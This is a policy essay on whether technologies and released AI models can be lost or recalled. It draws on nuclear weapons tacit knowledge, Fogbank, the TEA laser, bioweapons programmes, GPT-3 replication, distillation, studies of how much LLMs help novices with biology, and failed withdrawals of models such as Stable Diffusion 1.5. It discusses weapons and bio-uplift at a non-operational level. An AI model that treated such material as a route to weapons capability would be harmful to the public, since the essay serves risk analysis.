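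"Wear gloves" is also easy to write down once somebody has noticed it. Much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi call tacit knowledge may be like this, a long list of facts that nobody thought worth recording. They concede that what Los Alamos lacked in 1943 might have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, though they think the historical record suggests otherwise. For a country trying to copy a bomb, it makes little difference at first whether a missing instruction is impossible to write down or just unrecorded. But the distinction matters a lot for permanence, because a written instruction can survive the people who knew it.

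### What American designers said about judgement

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, most of them American. By then, weapons design seemed about as explicit as a craft can be. The laboratories simulated nuclear explosions with programs of up to a million lines, run on some of the fastest computers in the world.

The designers said that the programs weren't enough. One designer thought the programs captured at best 95% of the physics and sometimes only 50%. Designers adjusted them to fit the results of real explosions, and considered a prediction pretty good if the measured energy came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. The designers said they also relied on judgement, a feel for which results to trust and which small changes in a weapon mattered. A new designer took about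 five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

Manufacturing also depended on designers' judgement. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system to decide whether a part with a nick or scratch was still good enough to use. Very few people could make these judgements. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers, down from a peak of eighty around 1976.

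Many of these people had a reason to exaggerate, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and one of the main arguments against a ban was that only testing could keep their judgement sharp. But the minority who supported a ban agreed that judgement mattered, and so did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. A better objection is that nearly all of them had worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which small errors can ruin the result, while big, crude bombs tolerate larger errors.

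Their most worrying story was about a voluntary halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Some senior staff left, and those who remained came to trust the computer programs more. After testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. The designers had become more confident during the halt, even though they had less reason to be. A society that lost a skill in this way might not find out until it needed the skill again.

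In a 2007 reply to the uninvention argument, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, argued that knowledge of the weapons was spread over many specialties and that it changed with the laboratories' work instead of vanishing. If he is right, the retirement of fifty designers matters less than it seems to, because machinists, metallurgists and programmers each preserve part of the knowledge. But knowledge spread so widely may also be harder to put back together, because a country that closed its laboratories would have to find all those specialists again and get them to cooperate.

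### Slower, but still possible

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons work, so a future team wouldn't waste years wondering whether they were possible. It could also recruit people with related skills from nuclear power stations, or from the mining and diamond industries, which use shaped explosions. And it might settle for a crude bomb. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that a terrorist with enough plutonium could make one using steel kitchen mixing bowls. Nobody is known to have tried this, and other experts disagreed with Taylor, who later put his name to a less alarming assessment.

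An American experiment from the 1960s also suggests that designing a nuclear weapon is easier than building one. According to Nautilus, Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build it, and the Soviet and British teams had been held up by problems with crucibles, castings and detonators.

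The historian Michael Dennis accepts most of this evidence but draws a more modest lesson from it. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, he calls the absence of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other countries time for diplomacy or sanctions. But he thinks a country with money, time and a civil nuclear industry will be hard to stop if it makes the bomb a priority, and he cites North Korea.

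Dennis also points out that skills tend to get built into equipment. In the early days of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine that laboratories can now buy. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire somebody who had worked with its inventor. Today companies can buy particle accelerators for making computer chips.

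But buying equipment doesn't always help much. Iraq spent about fifteen years trying to build a nuclear bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. It bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies and obtained relevant computer programs, but it still had no workable design. International inspectors blamed a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid had also destroyed Iraq's main reactor in 1981. A DNA-copying machine is a finished tool, whereas Iraq had bought tools for making other tools. A file of model weights is much more like the DNA machine, because the developers' skill has already gone into it.

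### Fogbank

The United States later forgot how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, described what happened in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009).

A plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. It stopped in the 1990s, and by 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration began a programme to refurbish the old warheads, almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left. The production buildings were gone too, except for a small pilot plant for test batches. The agency recognised the danger and planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant, and look into an easier substitute. But it soon dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could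 make Fogbank again, having done so before. It did this even though it had warned, in a review of an earlier warhead programme, that such assumptions are often wrong.

The new factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians on standby.

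The missing knowledge concerned an impurity in the material. The programming periodical MSDN Magazine (2016) describes how engineers struggled for months to understand why their material performed badly before they traced the problem to modern cleaning processes. According to the popular history site Historic Mysteries, these processes removed a substance that had left a necessary impurity in the original Fogbank. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* also treats the impurity as the main point of Los Alamos's own account, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

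The original makers of Fogbank apparently didn't know how important the impurity was. If so, better records or longer apprenticeships might not have saved the recipe, because nobody had the crucial fact to pass on. The makers had succeeded partly by luck, until improved cleaning removed the impurity. The new makers understood the impurity's role, so they could control Fogbank's quality better than the old ones had.

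People have drawn stronger conclusions from Fogbank than the case supports. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, complains that others cited the loss as a reason to design entirely new warheads. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames poor planning and incompetent management at least as much as lost expertise. GAO's findings partly support this, since the factory opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. In *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, from June 2009, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis described the manufacturing concerns as resolved.

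Fogbank is still a real case of loss, and it happened under conditions that should have made loss unlikely. The material was vital to the United States' nuclear arsenal, and the country still had old warheads containing it and had stopped production for only a decade or two. But recovery wasn't very expensive. The $69 million was equal to about 3% of what the agency spent on refurbishing warheads between 2003 and 2008. Losing the recipe may be little more than a nuisance for an owner that wants a technology back and can afford to recover it.

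### Giving a technology up on purpose

A society can also stop using a technology that it still knows how to make, although nobody can guarantee that it won't start again. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argues that irreversibility comes in degrees, in response to people who think nuclear disarmament is pointless without such a guarantee. He builds on an earlier study by the London research group VERTIC, which ranked forms of disarmament by how costly and difficult rearming would be.

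In the easiest form of nuclear disarmament, a state takes its bombs apart but keeps the components and factories. In a more demanding form, it also gives up its means of making weapons. Ritchie extends the scale to include limits on nuclear power, since a country with reactors can rearm more easily than one without, then restrictions on other major weapons, and finally a culture that values military power less.

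No point on this scale is completely safe. Ritchie therefore adopts a distinction between total irreversibility, a permanent guarantee that is impossible to achieve, and adequate irreversibility, which means making reversal harder than it was. He also separates a state's capacity to rearm (its materials, expertise and buildings) from its intent to do so. Disarmament can reduce capacity, so that a state that changes its mind may be unable to rearm for years, or intent, so that a state may leave considerable capacity unused.

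He also argues that a nuclear arsenal lasts only if a government keeps paying for it, training recruits, replacing parts and persuading politicians that it is worth the trouble. If enough of that work stops, in his view, the system breaks down and becomes harder to rebuild.

South Africa is the nearest thing to a test of giving up a technology. It began its nuclear weapons programme in about 1971 and probably had a usable weapon by 1979. It had built up expertise by sending scientists abroad, officially to learn about peaceful nuclear energy. Carrigan reports that five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The government dismantled the weapons in the early 1990s and admitted in 1993 that they had existed. It kept its nuclear energy and enrichment programmes.

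South Africa therefore stopped well short of the far end of Ritchie's scale, because it gave up the weapons and the intention to have them but kept much of the capacity to make them again. Other countries might have some warning if it tried to rebuild them. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that American intelligence was able to follow the original programme in reasonable detail, even though it was small and secret.

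South Africa chose to give up its nuclear weapons even though its scientists still knew the physics behind them. People who make the foreclosure claim often count a withdrawal only if it can never be reversed, a standard this case would not meet.

But only one government had to decide to give up South Africa's nuclear weapons, and it controlled all of them. With a published model, everyone who has a copy would have to decide to give it up, and someone who kept using it at home would be much harder to notice than a uranium plant. South Africa also couldn't get rid of other countries' nuclear weapons, and the foreclosure claim is about having to live with what others have.

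### Loss that nobody chose: Tasmania

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that a society can lose technologies simply because it is too small. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians numbered perhaps 4,000 and had a simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. They didn't use bone tools, for example, although archaeologists have found older ones on the island.

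In Henrich's model, everybody in a group of N people tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people, through luck or experiment, do better. The average change in skill from one generation to the next is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, so it is larger for difficult skills. The number β measures how much the copies vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. In a large group, somebody will probably surpass the old master, and the next generation can copy that person. If nobody does, as may happen in a small group, the skill declines a little with each generation.

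Setting the change to zero gives the size of the smallest group that can maintain a skill, e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β for one skill, a group needs about 1,700 people to maintain it. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, the group needs about 4,600. An isolated population of 4,000 would keep the first skill and gradually lose the second, even if everyone valued and kept practising both.

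Critics have disputed both Henrich's history and his model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the Tasmanians' tools suited their environment and their way of getting food, so having fewer tools may have been a sensible adaptation. People who stop making something because they no longer need it haven't lost it in Henrich's sense. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the evidence linking population size to the complexity of tools is inconsistent, and that real people often don't learn by copying the best person in the group. If children mostly learn from their parents, for example, a bigger population helps much less.

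The objections are strong enough that Tasmania can't be treated as an established case of accidental loss. Henrich's equation still helps show what loss would require, because it applies only when copying introduces errors. A computer copies a file exactly, so α and β are both zero and the skill stored in the file never changes, even if the group is a single person. But people learn how to train new models partly from each other, so a small, isolated group could in principle lose that skill.

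### The conditions for loss

Together, these cases suggest four conditions that make the loss of a technology more likely. The conditions apply mainly to knowledge of how to make something. Unlike model files, nuclear warheads deteriorate and need new parts, so a country that forgets how to make the parts will eventually lose the warheads too.

The first condition is that few people have the skill. The United States had about fifty good weapons designers, and so few people knew the Fogbank process that the program lost nearly all of them to retirement. AI meets this condition only at the frontier, where a few companies know how to train the best models. Far more people can run or fine-tune a published model.

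The people who know how to make a technology also have to stop for a long time before it is lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest this would take two generations for nuclear weapons. The knowledge of how to make Fogbank was lost in only a decade or two because its makers had kept such poor records. Nobody has stopped developing AI for nearly that long, and existing model files would still work even after a long stop.

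A technology is easier to lose or give up if it has no commercial use. No company sells nuclear warheads to the public, so the skill of making them disappears when governments stop paying for it. Technologies that nobody wants can disappear from use even when the plans survive. An essay on the website Common Dreams gives the example of Project Orion, a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions that the physicist Freeman Dyson and others spent years designing. AI does not meet this condition, because companies make money from it and pay large numbers of people to practise the skills involved.

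Finally, the technology should need materials that are hard to get. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still can't build one without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A workforce of up to 45,000 built the reactors that made America's first plutonium. For AI, the nearest equivalent is advanced chips, which limit training far more than inference.

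## Replication studies and trials: how far know-how must pass between people

Nuclear weapons programmes can be slow for many reasons besides missing tacit knowledge, so a cheap laser is a better test of how much that knowledge matters. Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974) traces how laboratories learned to build a laser that cost between £500 and £2,000. British physicists seem to have had no military or commercial reason to hide the design at the time.

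### A laser that nobody built from articles alone

A Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser in early 1970. Its designers had found a way to run a gas laser at atmospheric pressure, which gave more power, without the electricity arcing across the gas. Someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

Eighteen months later Collins, a British sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed people at all of them, and then at the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using only written sources, even unpublished ones, although several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build a working laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or sent somebody to work there. Collins mapped twelve of these transfers, and four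 involved a person moving temporarily.

Contact often wasn't enough either. Laboratories sent people to look at a working laser, failed to build one that worked, and had to visit or telephone again. Two attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser also failed. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

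In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later explained a detail that the articles left out. The wire from the laser's heavy capacitor to the top electrode has to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram put it on the bench, where a heavy object naturally goes, and the wire was then too long for the laser to work.

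The short wire, like the Iranian engineers' need for gloves, was a fact nobody had recorded. Some laboratories instead took the written instructions too seriously. One source laboratory described the shape of its electrodes with equations and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to machine. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked.

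Collins estimates that the universities could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on the electrodes by talking to each other. But they saw each other as rivals. They let visitors in and answered their questions without volunteering anything, and one scientist admitted that he told the truth but "not the whole truth". So some of what looks like tacit knowledge in this case was ordinary information that people withheld.

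The study is strong evidence that articles weren't enough, but weaker evidence that nobody could have written a sufficient one. Collins concedes that he chose a field that suited his argument, one so new that nobody had picked up the skills as a student. A later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that decided to work from it still began by telephoning the authors to check the measurements.

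### Biological weapons programmes

People working in secret should have even more trouble than these physicists, who were free to visit each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached that conclusion in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, from archives and from interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She found that developing biological weapons was slow and expensive, and that programmes rarely got the results they expected, however much they spent. The work depends on specialised knowledge even more than most engineering does, because living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them.

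The Soviet Union had plenty of money and scientists, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sums up its weapons programme as one of "failed integration". The people at each stage of a weapon's development need to learn from those at the other stages, which is difficult in an organisation that keeps them apart.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons. Both the cult and South Africa's state programme were small, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found that they faced the same constraints as a huge bureaucracy. She argues that secrecy makes these constraints worse by restricting who can learn from whom. For example, a cult can't ask another laboratory why its experiment is failing.

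These cases don't show how much skill the easiest attack would need. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, which studies biological risks, object that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022 alone, so the basic skills can't be very rare.

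Jia and colleagues also say that the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills. Their disagreement with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is mostly about whether that is true. The claim is hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration would be dangerous.

### How long it took to copy GPT-3

The best-documented case of copying an AI model involves GPT-3, which is now several generations old. In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper about this language model (a model trained to predict text), which was far larger than its predecessors, but did not release its weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, examines how other organisations produced similar models.

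DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3 took 23 months. Researchers at Meta built that model, OPT-175B, and shared its weights with other researchers on request. EleutherAI, an independent collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but hadn't succeeded by the time of the study.

| Cottier's estimates | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
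|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including failed runs and experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of compute, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Algorithms and data mattered much less, because researchers had published most of the important ideas and data was comparatively cheap. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data they needed, but were held up because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be. He guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have been about another six months before anybody else made the same discovery.

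He also estimated how far money can replace skill. He thought that with a compute budget of about $2 million, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3, because they would have had to get almost everything right the first time. With $10 million, a team could have afforded failed runs and inefficient code, and about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough. These are one researcher's rough estimates, but they suggest that in 2022 a few million dollars could make up for missing tacit knowledge about training a model, without help from anybody at OpenAI.

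The replicators of GPT-3 therefore depended much less on personal contact than the laser builders did. One reason is that AI researchers publish software as well as articles. By 2022 anybody could download free programs for splitting a large training run across many chips, and several of the teams Cottier studied used them. A program can't omit a necessary step, the way an article about the laser could omit the length of a wire, because then it wouldn't run properly for its authors either. But a team can't learn from published software what to do when a training run goes wrong, which is why Cottier thought experience mattered.

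### Catching up by hiring, reading and distilling

More recent followers have been faster. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, describes two cases. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made limited information public. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, several other laboratories produced their own within months. Some used several times less training compute.

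Other laboratories can learn the leaders' methods by hiring their staff, hearing gossip, or working backwards from what they have published. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much each of these contributes, so it is hard to say whether AI laboratories need personal contact as the laser builders did. Just knowing that something works also helps, because laboratories then put serious effort into reproducing it. The same knowledge would have helped a country rebuilding a nuclear weapon.

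Hiring benefits the leaders too. Researchers have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral, but others move from poorer organisations to richer ones, especially from universities to companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying methods doesn't remove the need for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Some of those experiments must be attempts to invent something new, but the companies would presumably need fewer experiments if they could get complete recipes from their rivals. Khariton's team similarly repeated the Manhattan Project's calculations even though it had the plans of the bomb.

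Distillation avoids much of this problem, because a developer can train a student model without knowing how the teacher was trained. Epoch AI gives scores for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and for smaller models that another developer trained on R1's outputs. The sizes count the parameters (the numbers in a model's weights) that the model uses at each step.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
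|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model achieves most of its teacher's performance, and the smallest achieves less than half as much as the largest in both subjects. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of its output. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens.

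Distilled models may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can teach a model to reason across many kinds of task. Such reasoning seems to require large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and a developer has to build the systems for it. Epoch AI's overall guess is that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

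Epoch AI asked whether followers can compete at the frontier, but step 2 of the foreclosure argument requires only that they can reach a level somebody else reached earlier. An older estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level in the first stage of training fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. It estimates that the compute needed fell between 16-fold and 60-fold a year.

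A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model in about 25 months at the older rate, or in seven to ten months at the newer rates. The newer estimate comes from a line drawn through the few most efficient models, so it could easily be far off, and distillation may account for part of it. But it fits the short delays in the o1 case and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which puts the best open-weight models of early 2026 about four months behind the frontier.

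Distillation is also harder to prevent when a model's weights are open. A company can stop its rivals from distilling a hosted model by cutting off their accounts, or by never offering its best model to the public. Nobody can do that with R1, because anyone who keeps a copy of the weights can train other models on its outputs for as long as they want.

### Running a finished model

Running a model that somebody else has trained takes far less know-how than training one at the frontier, which requires experience that developers haven't fully written down. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that one very good computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course would need about three months to get BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, running without help. After that, $240 of compute would run it for a day and produce 150 million words. Hundreds or thousands of people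 already had the skill and resources to use such a model on their own in 2022, but only well-funded companies and their partners had made one.

By the time Collins was writing, Canadian firms had started selling finished TEA lasers, and the only British laboratory that had bought one did so after failing to build its own. The buyers didn't need to know why the wire had to be short, because the manufacturer had already made it short. Someone who downloads finished weights likewise doesn't need the know-how that went into making them.

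So if every leading AI company closed tomorrow, people might gradually lose the skill of training frontier models, but they would still have the models that developers had already released.

### What could still decay

A file of weights is useless without a program that connects the model's layers correctly and converts text into numbers and back. That program relies on other programs, including the ones that control the chips, and developers keep changing those programs. A model whose software nobody has updated for fifteen years may well fail to start on a new computer.

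People can repair this kind of decay more easily than the loss of Fogbank. They can store the old software alongside the weights, or make a new computer imitate an old one. If both fail, a programmer who has a description of the model can write a new program to run it, since the arithmetic is the same every time and fairly short to describe, and can check the result against outputs from the old version. Somebody will probably be willing to do this work for a popular model. An obscure one might be lost, though it is also less likely to matter.

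Missing documentation is a subtler problem. Many models give poor answers unless the conversation is in a particular format. Somebody who found an old model file without its instructions might get it running and conclude that the model had never been much good. The physicists whose copy of a laser did nothing were in a somewhat similar position, but rebuilding a laser takes days or weeks, while trying another format takes seconds.

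Losing the training data would matter only to people who wanted to remake a model or find out what it had learned from. Cottier estimated that collecting the raw data for GPT-3 cost about $660,000, roughly a thirtieth of what a typical project to develop such a model spent on compute, so replacing it was a small part of the expense. Somebody who collected the data again decades later would find many of the original web pages gone or changed. They probably couldn't train the same model, but they could train an equivalent one, which is enough for step 2.

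### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

Some people think that an AI model trained on a vast amount of text could pass on experts' skills after they have gone, or teach those skills to a beginner who has never met an expert. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees. She argues that new tools don't remove the expertise barrier, because they create problems that take new expertise to solve, according to a summary of her position by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches.

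The largest test so far took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received training only in safety and how to use language models.

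The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The main measure was how many people completed the middle three. Four people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were added in the last weeks. The companies' filters against dangerous biological questions were off, so the filters don't explain the result.

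So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggest there may be some benefit. In the group with language models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, the share of people who reached the step was also higher with language models. Pooling the tasks gave a best estimate that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

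The 55% success rate among participants who had neither a mentor nor a language model may matter more than the comparison between the groups. The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, since people usually learn sterile technique, and how to recognize a healthy cell by sight, from a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show a hand movement without anyone having to describe it in words. The trial supports Revill and Jefferson's earlier argument that information technology was partly eroding the tacit-knowledge barrier.

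Hong and colleagues suggest that language models do better on written tests than in the laboratory partly because laboratory work needs skills that text conveys badly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) gives a less reassuring explanation. SecureBio, working with the research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, a problem that a computer can solve.

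The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with language models who reached that stage as having asked for the right materials. But many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded, a success rate of 41% for the practical part compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so 41% is probably too high for beginners in general. Still, many of the failures came from bad plans rather than poor manual skill, and the language models had often given incorrect advice.

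Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They tested the models' advice, and a new laboratory trial with beginners could still turn out differently. But the 2025 result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a current model.

Language models already help beginners a great deal on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The beginners with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison. The study appeared in February 2026, so it tested no models newer than that winter's. The models often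 did better alone than with a beginner using them.

This fits the trouble participants had with the DNA task, which was also a computer problem but came without a neatly written question. They had to know what to ask and what to show the model, and had no good way to recognise a wrong answer. Using a language model well is partly a tacit skill, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would predict, although users seem to need less of it with better models.

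Even recent models are weak at expert judgement, which is at the difficult end of Jia and colleagues' range. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of biology laboratories and asked AI agents to choose the next experiment. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both current in the autumn of 2026, each met about 41% of the criteria, and Gemini 3.8 Flash met 18%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well and did better with a one-sentence hint. They had the relevant knowledge but often didn't see which part mattered. The test is small, comes from a start-up, and treats the laboratory's decision as the right answer, which it may not always have been. But working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. According to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found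 that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

Language models are therefore best at passing on what Jia and colleagues call weak tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but usually don't, such as the short wire and the gloves. Once someone has mentioned a detail like these, a model may learn it and tell a beginner who would never have found the original source. A model is much less able to teach a hand movement. It also couldn't have learned the secret of Fogbank from the original makers, who apparently didn't know it themselves.

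A released model also keeps its faults unless somebody retrains it or gives it better tools. A beginner who relies on an open-weight model no better than those in the 2025 trial will therefore keep getting bad advice about DNA. The bad advice offers protection only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that gives good advice.

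## Records of released models: withdrawal, use and misuse

Step 1 of the foreclosure argument is that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Companies have tried several times since 2023 to withdraw models that people had already downloaded, so there is some evidence about what happens.

### A leak, and a release that lasted about a day

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and began sending the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody shared the weights publicly over a file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove links, but it couldn't delete the copies on people's computers. Programmers were soon adapting LLaMA for their own purposes.

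The leak's long-run effect is harder to judge. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for nearly anyone to download. If Meta would have done so without the leak, the leak only gave the public this kind of model four or five months early. But Meta may have found it easier to publish Llama 2 because LLaMA was already circulating widely, in which case the leak also helped cause the later release.

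In April 2024 a research team at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later. The team said it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output, which Microsoft required before a release. By then other people had downloaded the weights, and some of them posted copies. The team had no particular reason to think the model was dangerous, so the copies may have done little harm. But the recall came too late even though conditions were close to the best possible, since the team noticed its mistake almost immediately and controlled the official page.

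### The deletion of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-documented withdrawal of a released model is Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the American company Runway released in October 2022. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, describes its history. Runway built on earlier work by a research group in Munich, and the British company Stability AI provided the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a huge public index of pictures on the internet.

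In June 2023, Thorn and researchers at Stanford University reported that offenders were using the model to make sexual images of children. That December, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that the training dataset contained hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse.

*Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) quotes Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who said, "We can't take that back," because many people had the model on their own machines. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, didn't expect to recover those copies either, but he wanted legitimate websites to stop offering the model so that only people who looked in the worst parts of the internet would find it.

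The model stayed on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, for another eight months. In the summer of 2024 two AI safety experts, David Evan Harris and David Willner, asked Hugging Face and Runway why it was still there. The model disappeared at the end of August. According to their IEEE Spectrum essay, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), people had downloaded it over 6 million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the site.

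Harris and Willner thought their questions had probably prompted the deletion, but Runway told reporters that it was retiring research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. No court or government seems to have ordered Runway to delete the model, and Hugging Face said it hadn't removed it.

After the deletion, one widely used program that looked up settings on Runway's page stopped working properly for people who had no saved copy, until they directed it to another copy. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it, and other users soon put copies on Hugging Face itself.

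Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, ranked everything added to Hugging Face in the year to August 2025 by its share of downloads. DeepSeek-R1 was the most popular new release, with 2.8%. Two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth, with 2.4% and 1.1%. Together, the copies apparently drew more downloads than DeepSeek-R1, although Stable Diffusion 1.5 was nearly three years old and its owner had withdrawn it. Some of the copies' downloads were probably automatic.

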